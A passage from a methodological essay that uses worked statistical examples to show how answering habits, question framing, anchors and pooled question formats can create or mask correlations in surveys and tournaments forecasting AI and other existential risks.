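The second row resembles the risk estimates in the summit survey. The gap roughly doubles between that row and the last, so the covariance rises almost fourfold. The majority's variance falls much more, by a factor of 144, because answers that average 1% and cannot go below 0 cannot vary much. Rare events are therefore vulnerable mainly because informed people give such similar answers that a few stray ones account for most of the variation. In a survey of 59 people with opinions like those in the last row, a single respondent who answered 50 to both questions would produce a correlation of about 0.91.

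These examples assume that anyone who writes 50 once will write it again. The Dutch experiment suggests weaker consistency, which makes the covariance only a quarter as large. If 10% of answers to each question are 50, and writing 50 on one question correlates at 0.25 with writing it on the other, the correlation in the last row falls from 0.98 to 0.25. For very unlikely events, nearly all the variation comes from the 50s, so the correlation between two forecasts is close to the correlation between writing 50 on one question and writing it on the other.

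Asking about the good outcome instead of the bad one doesn't remove the correlation. If a survey asks how likely humanity is to survive and most people answer 99%, those who write 50 are 49 points below them. On a question about another danger, the same people are above most respondents, so the correlation between the two questions is −0.98. Once a researcher subtracts the survival answers from 100 to make the questions comparable, it returns to 0.98. Fifty-fifty answers make forecasts of unlikely events correlate positively with one another and negatively with forecasts of likely events, even if the events are unrelated. This pattern distinguishes them from a habit of writing high numbers for everything, which would make all of these correlations positive.

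A minority with sincere views can produce the same correlation as a confused one. If 10% of respondents sincerely think there is an even chance that AI will cause human extinction, and also an even chance that it will permanently disempower humanity, the correlation is again 0.98. It then reflects the real opinion of a small group, but doesn't show how the other 90% connect the two ideas. A question about a risk that people alarmed by AI have no special reason to fear, such as a large asteroid strike this century, would help to separate them from people who write 50 whenever they are unsure.

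### When doubt pulls answers towards the middle

Few people who are unsure of a probability answer exactly 50%, but many move their answers towards it. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) ran online experiments with more than 3,000 participants, who valued lotteries, drew conclusions from evidence and forecast economic variables such as stock returns and inflation. In the tasks about evidence, participants stated a probability and then said how certain they were that the correct answer was close to it. Less certain participants gave answers nearer to 50%, so they overestimated unlikely events and underestimated likely ones. Harder problems made people less certain and moved their answers closer to 50%. Each person's uncertainty was also fairly consistent, with a correlation of about 0.7 across repeated decisions of the same kind.

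A simple version of this pull is

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × 50

where w is 0 for someone who reports the belief unchanged and 1 for someone who always writes 50. It is the same as the stretching of agree–disagree answers, with a midpoint of 50 and a stretch of 1 − w. If the beliefs are unrelated to each other and to w,

added covariance = (50 − average belief₁) × (50 − average belief₂) × variance of w

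Suppose beliefs average 1% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and w has a mean and standard deviation of 0.05. This mild pull toward 50% raises the average answer only from 1% to about 3.5%, but it adds 49 × 49 × 0.0025, or about 6, to the covariance. That raises the correlation between two unrelated forecasts from 0 to 0.62. If beliefs averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the same pull would barely change the correlation.

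It is debatable whether this pull counts as a method effect. Enke and Graeber could compare many of their participants' answers with a correct one, but no correct figure is available for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Someone who first thinks of 1%, considers how little anybody knows about future machines and settles on 10% may be giving an honest judgment. That doubt is part of what the person believes about AI, and it could reasonably affect their answers to several questions about AI. The pull looks more like a method effect when it depends on the scale. If a person writes 10% on a scale with a visible middle but "1 in 1,000" when asked for odds, the two answers do not express the same stable belief.

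A researcher could easily mistake uncertainty for pessimism. Most people think the worst outcomes are unlikely, so uncertain respondents give higher percentages than confident ones on questions about disasters. They also give lower percentages on questions about good outcomes that most people expect.

### Careless answers and answers from language models

Some respondents answer carelessly, without reading or thinking about the questions. Huang, Liu and Bowling showed in *Insufficient Effort Responding* (2015) that this can also strengthen correlations, although survey researchers had long assumed that it adds random noise and so weakens them. Careless answers tend to average near the middle of the scale. If attentive people average well below the middle on two measures, careless people score higher on both, just like the 10% who chose random percentages. Huang, Liu and Bowling found this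 pattern in a personality questionnaire, a simulation and a sample of employees.

Zorowitz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in online psychiatric research, where most people report few symptoms. Participants who ticked boxes at random seemed to have many symptoms, and because they were also careless in a cognitive task, the symptoms appeared to be linked to poor performance. The links vanished when the researchers excluded people whose questionnaire answers showed signs of carelessness. Larger samples made false findings more likely, because the correlation doesn't shrink while the statistical test gets better at detecting it.

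Language models may now be another group of unusual respondents, since people can have a chatbot fill in online surveys for them. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree. Braun gave five models, which newer ones have since overtaken, questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question appeared as a neutral choice between two options and in several yes-or-no versions. In English, the models chose an option between 31% and 203% more often when "no" stood for it than when the question was neutral. Four of the five models also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, so the bias was towards the word itself. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

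The models were classifying legal texts, not posing as survey respondents, so the result may not carry over to opinions about AI. If it did, it would create a problem that the usual check for acquiescence could miss. Suppose that 10% of respondents agree with everything and the rest accept any given claim half the time. The correlation between answers to two unrelated claims is then 0.09, and comparing answers to a statement and its negation reveals the habit. Now suppose that another 10% of the responses come from models that always say "no". The two habits cancel out on average, so the comparison no longer reveals them, but the correlation rises to 0.20.

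Percentages raise a different problem, which Braun did not test. If several respondents paste the same questions into the same model, they may all submit similar numbers. They would then affect the correlation in the same way as the small group in the derivation above, and the size of their effect would depend on how far the model's numbers were from the answers of people who didn't use it.

### Which AI surveys are exposed

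Response styles are most likely to distort correlations in surveys of the general public that use paid online panels. Participants have a reason to finish quickly, and many have never thought about the chance of an AI catastrophe. The difference between the two American panels in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* suggests that the size of the problem depends heavily on how well the company running a panel manages it.

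AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so they should answer 0, 50 or 100 less often. When the Dutch respondents typed their answers into a box, those with lower numeracy gave these answers about 9 percentage points more often than the others. But the overall rate was 31%, so the more numerate half must still have given them at least 22% of the time, though some of those answers were no doubt sincere.

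Forecasters are least likely to end with a "no idea" answer in a project such as the XPT, whose participants worked on their forecasts for months and tried to persuade one another. But experts can still have habits at the low end of the scale. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999) asked two cancer specialists for large numbers of probabilities. They noticed that marking several on one line seemed to encourage the specialists to space the marks attractively. The specialists also said that oncologists hardly ever call anything impossible and prefer "improbable", which they took to mean 5% or less, although people in earlier studies had placed the word at about 15%.

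Small differences of this kind can matter when experts think an event is very unlikely. Suppose that 90% of a group give independent answers to two questions, averaging 0.5% on each with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The other 10% never go below 5% for any serious danger and write 5% both times. The correlation between the answers to the two questions is then 0.89, even though the subgroups' averages differ by only 4.5 points and no one has written 50% or answered carelessly.

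## When does question wording create a correlation, and when does it only shift the average?

An expert who never writes less than 5% for a serious danger might write "1 in 1,000" if a survey asked for odds. The form of a question can change answers as much as respondents' habits can. But everyone in a survey usually gets the same form, and a question that pushes all the answers up does not make them correlate. A leading question may therefore bias the average risk estimate without distorting the correlations.

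### Equal shifts, unequal shifts and mixed versions

A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from a change in wording or format while the event in question stays the same. Suppose each person would give a certain answer to a neutral version of the question, and the wording adds something to it:

answer = neutral answer + shift

If a wording raises everyone's answer by 10 points, the average rises by 10 points and the correlations stay the same. A wording that doubled every answer wouldn't change them either, because it would double the standard deviation too.

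Wording can create a correlation if it moves some people more than others. When the shifts are unrelated to people's opinions,

covariance of answers = covariance of neutral answers + covariance of shifts

The last term is positive if the same people react strongly to the wording of both questions. Acquiescence is a special case in which a person's shift is the same on every statement.

Wording can also create a correlation if a researcher pools people who saw different versions of the questions. Suppose a share p of respondents saw a version that raises the average by gap₁ on one question and gap₂ on the other. Even if that version moves everyone who sees it equally,

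covariance of answers = covariance within each version + p(1 − p) × gap₁ × gap₂

The last term is the same one that a small group of "fifty-fifty" answers produced, but here it can arise without anyone having an unusual answering habit. Assigning the versions at random does not remove it, because that balances the two groups' opinions but leaves the gap between their answers. The term is zero only if the versions produce the same average on at least one of the two questions.

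### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

A public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT produced an unusually large framing effect. In a summary written with the institute, Williams describes the 912 respondents as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and experts (6% and 3%).

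The institute then asked the same group the question in a different form. It showed them ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

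It isn't clear what caused the drop, because people saw the examples and the new format together, and they were also answering for the second time. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, emphasised the examples. He thinks people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. When the institute repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger was unsure whether such people are badly calibrated or are just trying to say that the risk is very low.

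Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about what caused the effect. One expected it to persist even with hardly any examples, because people meet odds when they think about lotteries and percentages when they think about elections. Another suspected the examples and suggested showing one group the tiny probabilities as percentages and another group odds for fairly common events, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. This would at least roughly separate the influence of the examples from that of the odds format.

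AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016, doubts that the result undermines its own figures. It argues in its *FAQ* that someone who really meant 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That seems a good argument against rounding as an explanation, but a weaker one against the experiment itself, since a group with a median of 5% later gave a median of 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts also gives better reasons for caution: to its knowledge the effect has appeared only once, the odds may be no more reliable than the percentages, and researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher percentages than the rest. One member of the institute's staff, writing personally, guessed that the tournament's own participants were less susceptible than the public, but by September 2024 nobody had tried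 the odds format on them.

We cannot infer anything about correlations from a drop in the average alone, even one this large. In an invented example, measured in powers of ten (1 in 100 is −2 and 1 in 1,000 is −3), percentage answers to two questions are unrelated, and each set has a standard deviation of 1.5. Everyone then answers again in odds, and the average falls by six on both questions in each of three cases. If every person's answers fall by exactly six, the correlation remains zero. If the falls vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each person's fall is the same on both questions, the correlation becomes 0.5² ÷ (1.5² + 0.5²), or 0.10. If the standard deviation of the falls is 2 instead, the correlation is 0.64.

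### Examples and offered values as anchors

People can differ in how they react to an anchor, which is a number that draws answers towards itself. Some, for example, chose the lowest number on the list. Suppose that 30% of respondents always choose the lowest example, which is 1 in 10 million, while the other 70% answer two questions independently, averaging 1 in 10,000 with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. The correlation between the logarithms of the answers is then 0.55. If a researcher deleted a few examples so that the lowest was 1 in 300,000, the 30% would answer closer to everyone else's average and the correlation would fall to 0.23, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

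Percentage questions can contain anchors too. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley in which the lowest option was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled a "Slight possibility". Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million had to give the same answer as someone who put it at one in a hundred. A floor like that can hide a real correlation among people who think the risk is tiny, because it removes the differences between their answers. It has much less effect on a correlation calculated from ordinary percentages, where the difference between 0.0001% and 1% is small.

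The tournament's background material on AI risk showed forecasters seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts openly based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, while superforecasters objected that this was one philosopher's opinion. If everyone moved the same fraction of the way towards a published figure, the answers would become more alike but their correlations would not change. The correlations could change if some people moved further than others, but a list of AI estimates gives people no number to copy when they forecast nuclear war. This could connect the two forecasts only if people deferred to published estimates of both risks.

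People can also choose a familiar number that doesn't match what they mean. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%. If another optimist writes 1%, the 14-point difference may have little to do with AI. To find out which formats work best, Karger proposed asking people about events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, and seeing which format brings their answers closest to the truth.

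### What happens when a researcher mixes formats

The institute's odds experiment also shows how much pooling answers from different formats could distort a correlation. Suppose half of a new sample answers both extinction questions in percentages and the other half answers both in odds, and the medians for the two formats differ by as much as they did in the public survey. Suppose also that, within each format, the two answers are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten.

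A 750,000-fold difference is 5.88 powers of ten. With half the sample in each format, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the difference adds 0.25 × 5.88², or about 8.6, to the covariance and to the variance of each question. The variance within each format is 1.5², or 2.25. The pooled correlation is therefore 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 2.25), or about 0.79. (Using the slightly smaller drop for AI-caused extinction on the second question gives the same figure.)

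The pooled correlation would hardly depend on what people actually think. It would be 0.90 if the answers within each format correlated at 0.50, and still 0.69 if they correlated at −0.50.

Smaller format effects do much less harm:

| Difference between formats, on both questions | Pooled correlation of unrelated answers |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.01 |
| 10-fold | 0.10 |
| 100-fold | 0.31 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.50 |
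| 750,000-fold | 0.79 |

The pooled correlation also depends on whether the analysis uses raw percentages or their logarithms. If the percentage group averages 10% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the odds group's answers are all practically zero, the pooled correlation of the raw percentages is only 0.18. Logarithms often suit very small probabilities better, but they greatly magnify a difference between formats.

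If half the sample sees each format, and one format raises the average answer to both questions by d standard deviations, pooling the two halves produces a correlation of d² ÷ (d² + 4) between otherwise unrelated answers. This holds for any scale. A difference of half a standard deviation gives a correlation of about 0.06, and one standard deviation gives 0.20. The formula assumes that each person gets the same format for both questions. If a survey drew the format separately for each question, the two shifts would be independent and would not create a correlation.

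### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Pooling is risky with AI Impacts' surveys because they ask about the timing of future AI in two ways. In the fixed-years version, respondents see a date and give the probability that a milestone will have occurred by then. In the fixed-probabilities version, they see a probability and give the year. AI Impacts assigns people to one version at random and, to reduce confusion, keeps them in it for every question of this type. Converting all the answers into dates and then correlating the dates for two milestones would mix formats in the way the formula describes. Calculating the correlation within each version avoids the problem.

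The effect of question wording depends on how the versions differ. The best recent comparison comes from a survey on a different subject. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when there would be an AI system with subjective experience, meaning one that can perceive and feel from its own point of view. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, and others gave dates for fixed probabilities.

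| Version | Median, AI researchers | Median, US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues compared the versions by fitting a continuous probability distribution to each person's answers. The median forecasts from the two versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.882). If the same holds for other AI milestones, pooling people's median dates across versions should add little to a correlation.

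The raw answers from the two versions agree less for dates later in the century. Researchers who were given a date put the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2100 at 70%, while those who were given a probability thought it would already be 90% by then. Members of the public gave 60% by 2100 in the fixed-dates version and 90% by 2075 in the fixed-probabilities version. An obvious reason is that people in the fixed-probabilities version could not choose "never". When the survey asked everyone directly, the median probability that AI would never have subjective experience was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. Pooling the two versions could therefore distort a correlation based on forecasts for 2100 more than one based on median dates.

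Even within one version of a question, a few very late dates could dominate an ordinary correlation involving answers given as years, much as a few answers of 50% dominate when everyone else writes 1%. The researchers' median year for a 50% chance was 2050, but the mean was 2101 and the standard deviation was 207 years, so a few people must have given dates many centuries away.

People may also react differently to the format even when the two versions have equal averages. A format could push half of them towards later dates and the other half towards earlier ones, changing the correlations without moving the average. To detect that, researchers need the same people's answers in both formats. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, collected such answers from 1,147 online respondents. People answered two sets of six questions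 about uncertain quantities in the first of seven surveys and again in the fifth, with the formats reversed. Researchers can therefore check whether people who change their answer a lot on one question also change their answers a lot on the others.

### Two names for full automation

AI Impacts found a much larger difference when it changed the name of the milestone. The newest edition of its survey, published in September 2026, contains answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. They gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042, which the survey defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was when every occupation could be automated, the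 answer was 2098. In the 2023 edition, the dates were 2047 and 2116.

If a machine can do every task better and more cheaply than a person, it is hard to see which occupation would be left for another 56 years. The survey's organisers say the reason for the gap is unclear, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents who read it that way were forecasting a later event, so their later date was not a framing effect. Portfolio, however, says the question is about when occupations can be automated, which points to capability alone.

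Mixing question versions can weaken a real correlation between beliefs as well as create a false one. Suppose a researcher treats both dates as measures of when advanced AI will arrive and correlates them with estimates of extinction risk. The choice of milestone moves the dates by 56 years but probably has little effect on the extinction estimates. If it has none, pooling the versions adds variance to the dates but nothing to the covariance, which weakens the correlation. If half the sample answered each version, and the dates had a standard deviation of 30 years within each (an invented figure), a correlation of −0.25 within each version would shrink to −0.18 in the pooled sample.

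### Three ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts also shows each respondent one of three versions of its question about extinction. The first is about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second limits this to the next 100 years, and the third is about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. AI Impacts reports that the medians in 2023 were all 5% or 10%, and takes this as evidence that the result is robust.

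The similar averages suggest that pooling the versions does little to distort correlations. In the newest edition, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for all three together, so the two narrower versions combined must have averaged close to the general one. Even if two versions differed by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 24 points as in the summit survey, pooling them would add only about 0.01 to a correlation, and only if the wording shifted answers to the other question just as much.

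It is less certain that the similarity shows stable beliefs. The 2023 median for the general version was 5%, so the median of 10% must belong to one of the narrower versions, although a narrower event can't be more likely than the general one that includes it. Different people answered each version, so chance could have produced this. Many respondents write 5 or 10, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few answers change. But respondents who thought carefully about what each version included should have given lower figures for the narrower ones, and the medians show no sign of that. Some people may have one number for "AI goes terribly wrong" and give it whatever the exact question is.

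### Does the survey presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk to questions about how much to worry. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

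Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts later told critics that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that researchers who had thought little about the subject had the same median of 5%. It also said that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

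These replies deal well with the worry that alarmed researchers were more likely to take part. They do less to answer Dietterich's complaint. All three extinction wordings share the perspective he objects to, so comparing them can't show how it affects the answers. A better check would compare the extinction estimates of people who had first considered everyday risks with those of everyone else.

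If Dietterich is right and the framing raises everyone's estimate by a similar amount, the published medians are too high but the correlations are unaffected. The correlations would change if the framing affected researchers differently, for example if some accepted the survey's premises and others answered as if they were in doubt. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence will ever exist and a 10% chance of disaster if it does. The right answer is 10% when the question tells them to assume that it will exist, and 5% when it doesn't. If some respondents consistently ignore the assumption, their answers to all such questions will be too low, which is enough to make those answers correlate.

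### Earlier questions and the wish to be consistent

Earlier questions can also affect later answers. In the AI Impacts survey, everyone first considers "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" and later answers one of the three extinction questions. AI Impacts treats the earlier question as another check on people's views, but someone who remembers writing 5% may write it again to look consistent, which would make the check less independent.

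A simple model treats the second answer as a mixture of the person's own belief and the number they have already given:

second answer = (1 − w) × second belief + w × first answer

Suppose people seek consistency by moving their second answer a fraction w of the way from their actual belief towards their first answer. If the two beliefs are unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between the answers is w ÷ √(w² + (1 − w)²). That is 0.11 when people move a tenth of the way and 0.24 when they move a fifth. The correlation appears even if everyone moves by the same fraction, because their first answers differ. Consistency seeking is therefore an exception to the rule that a uniform reaction leaves correlations unchanged. No one seems to have measured w for AI forecasts.

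Some consistency between answers comes from correct arithmetic. The public survey asked about extinction from any cause and extinction caused by AI, and the first probability can't be smaller than the second. If people's estimates of AI risk and of all other extinction risks were unrelated and varied equally, and each person added them correctly, AI risk would still correlate at 0.71 with the total. That correlation would not show that people who fear AI also fear other things.

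Inference between beliefs is harder to distinguish from consistency seeking, because both can produce the same finished questionnaire. A respondent might write 2030 for the arrival of AGI and 3% for the chance of a catastrophe, notice that the two look odd together, and change the 3% to 15%. Perhaps the early date gave them a reason for concern that they had ignored when they wrote 3%, which would be a real inference even if the survey prompted it. Or perhaps they only wanted their answers to look sensible.

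Removing the earlier answer from view should help distinguish inference from number-matching. Someone who infers high risk from an early date should give roughly the same risk estimate if the risk question comes first or arrives alone a month later, while someone who was only matching an earlier number has no reason to. Researchers could also change the first answer without giving people any information about AI, for instance by asking one group for the chance of nuclear war as a percentage and another group for the odds. Both groups would then give the chance of an AI catastrophe as a percentage. If the group that gave lower estimates for nuclear war also gave lower estimates for AI, the number they had just written would be a more likely explanation than anything they had inferred about AI.

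## Do forecasters who rate AI risk high give high numbers to every risk?

A forecaster who has just given a high number for nuclear war may give a similar one for AI because of it, but the two answers could also match for many other reasons. The XPT is useful for studying these reasons because the same people judged the risk of several kinds of disaster.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they debated 59 questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

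According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The main results did not appear in a journal until 2025, when Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

### A high correlation without a coefficient

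When it announced the results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that predictions about risk were "highly correlated across topics". People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. The institute didn't give a coefficient in the announcement or say whether it had correlated raw percentages, their logarithms or their ranks.

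The type of correlation matters because most estimates of extinction risk are close to zero, so a few high ones could dominate a correlation of raw percentages but not one of ranks. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, says its evaluators wanted more statistical measures. It also says the journal version doesn't seem to include them, but it bases this on a language model's comparison of the two versions.

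### What each explanation predicts

Scale use and pessimism are hard to tell apart here because extinction is bad and most forecasters think it is unlikely. Questions about good or likely outcomes would help separate them. The table shows how, comparing people who have one of four tendencies with a forecaster who has none.

| Tendency | Unlikely disaster | Unlikely good news | Likely disaster | Likely good news |
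|---|---|---|---|---|
| High numbers for everything | higher | higher | higher | higher |
| Pull towards 50% | higher | higher | lower | lower |
| Refusal to go below a few percent | higher | higher | same | same |
| General pessimism | higher | lower | higher | lower |

All four tendencies raise the numbers people give for unlikely disasters, so they cannot be told apart from a correlation between forecasts of AI extinction and nuclear extinction. A control forecast about unlikely good news, such as a cure for every cancer by 2030, would separate pessimism from the other three.

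The risks themselves may also be linked. An AI system could help somebody design a virus, and a forecaster might count the resulting pandemic as both an AI risk and a biological one. In a hypothetical example, forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe have a standard deviation of 8 points, and every forecaster thinks a quarter of such catastrophes would involve an engineered pandemic. Their estimates of all other pandemics have a standard deviation of 4 points and are unrelated to their views on AI. The AI and pandemic forecasts then correlate at 0.45, even though the example assumes no general pessimism or unusual use of the scale.

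This explanation predicts that forecasts of extinction from AI will correlate more strongly with forecasts for engineered pathogens than with forecasts for natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. General pessimism, or a habit of giving high or low numbers, should produce a correlation with natural causes too. The tournament asked about both kinds of risk, so its data allow the comparison. Links between events can also make forecasts correlate negatively, because humanity can die out only once. A person who thinks AI will probably kill everyone by 2040 should give a lower chance that nuclear war will do it in 2070.

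A forecaster's view of how events are linked is different from a correlation across forecasters. A forecaster may think that an AI disaster would make nuclear war much more likely, yet give each a tiny probability.

Finally, the correlation may come from pooling experts with superforecasters, if experts give higher numbers on every topic. In that case, it should shrink when researchers analyse the two groups separately, but they would still have to explain why experts give higher numbers across such different topics.

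### Experts, superforecasters and effective altruists

In percentage points, the gap between experts and superforecasters is largest for AI. The median estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, a difference of 2.6 points. For extinction through nuclear war, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes 0.55% and 0.074%, a difference of about half a point. But the gaps are almost the same proportionally, since the experts' figure is 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war.

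The formula for pooled groups gives a rough idea of how much correlation these gaps could produce. Each is about 0.9 powers of ten. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of one power of ten and were unrelated across topics, pooling the groups would produce a correlation of about 0.16. To reach 0.50, the standard deviation would have to be only about 0.44, which would put some two thirds of each group within a factor of three of its typical answer. People disagree about extinction much more than that, so a high correlation on this scale probably also exists within the groups. (The expert medians come from specialists in each topic, so they describe partly different people, and the gaps for experts as a whole may differ.)

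The division between participants who are involved in effective altruism and those who aren't may matter more. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI and engineered pandemics. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended one of its meetups. If these shares apply to all participants, about 42 people had attended, including about 34 experts. If attendees' answers on two risks were 30 times higher than everyone else's, with a standard deviation of one power of ten within each group, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.29.

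Members of a movement may share information and arguments, or they may repeat the same published numbers. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which some experts used for their AI forecasts, allows a small test of the second possibility. Ord put the existential risk over a century at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. The nuclear experts' median forecast for extinction from nuclear war was 5.5 times Ord's figure, even though existential risk is broader than extinction. Copying Ord therefore can't explain why experts gave higher numbers for nuclear war as well as AI.

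The same medians limit how much a pull towards 50% could explain. Using the earlier formula, a person who believes the risk from nuclear war is 0.074% needs to move only about 1% of the way towards 50% to report 0.55%. The same pull would raise a 0.38% estimate for AI to only about 0.9%, well below the experts' 3%. A pull strong enough to reach 3% would raise the nuclear figure to about 2.7%. So if experts and superforecasters had the same beliefs and differed only in this pull, it would have to be about five times as strong for AI as for nuclear war.

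A proportional habit fits these two medians better. Superforecasters have practice with scored forecasts and may be more willing to write 0.1% where someone else with the same belief would write 1%. The groups' estimates for a catastrophe of any kind by 2100 were proportionally closer, at 20% and 9%, as expected if the habit mainly affects very small numbers. But superforecasters may simply think that disasters are very unlikely to kill everyone, which would produce the same pattern.

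Participants in a long tournament may still rush some of their forecasts. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and thought that other people had often written their notes hastily. At 90 minutes each, 59 questions would take almost 90 hours. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Habit can affect rushed answers more, so if the experts rushed more than the superforecasters, the effects of habit would be hard to separate from those of group membership.

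### Agreement about the near future

The tournament report also compared the participants most and least concerned about AI, and its abstract describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between them on 45 shorter-run indicators. If the most concerned participants generally wrote high numbers, the two groups should have differed on these questions too. Karger and colleagues similarly found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range.

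The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. If experts had inflated all their probabilities, they would probably have done worse, provided enough of the questions asked for probabilities.

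The 45 indicators are better evidence about scale use if many of them were probability questions, especially about rare events. The abstract doesn't specify how many were probability questions, or how many of those concerned rare events. A forecaster who dislikes writing small percentages has no reason to answer unusually when predicting a price or a test score, so agreement on such questions does little to rule out differences in scale use.

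Two groups could agree on the probabilities of ordinary events and still differ in habits that matter only near zero. Refusing to go below 3% has no effect on a forecast of 40%. Moving every forecast 5% of the way towards 50% raises 0.38% to 2.9%, more than seven times the original figure, but raises 40% only to 40.5%. Nobody would notice a half-point difference between the groups' forecasts of ordinary events.

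Forecasts of rare events with near dates would provide a better test. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for catastrophes by 2030 in its comparison with earlier tournaments. If people who are worried about AI in 2100 give the same tiny numbers as everyone else for disasters by 2030, they are willing to give tiny numbers. The finding by Karger and colleagues is some evidence that they do, but they don't specify in their abstract whether the short-range forecasts included catastrophes.

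Karger and colleagues prefer a motivational explanation. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast is less likely to embarrass them. This would make forecasts for 2100 more extreme than forecasts for 2024, even if everyone used percentages the same way. It could also make forecasts of different dangers correlate, if people who want to confirm that the world is in peril do so for each danger.

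The same study found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. This could be because people often assume that others think as they do, but it could also come from how they use the probability scale. Someone who writes 10% for a likelihood that others call 1% may also write too large a number when guessing their answers. The tournament participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates for catastrophe and extinction from every source. That may be because most participants gave low estimates, and people find it easier to predict the views of a group they belong to.

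### Thirty percent over a thousand years

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of work by 22 people in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and through the effective altruism community.

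The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered human extinction and any collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. By the end, the median forecast was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned. The groups were much closer on some other questions.

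| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
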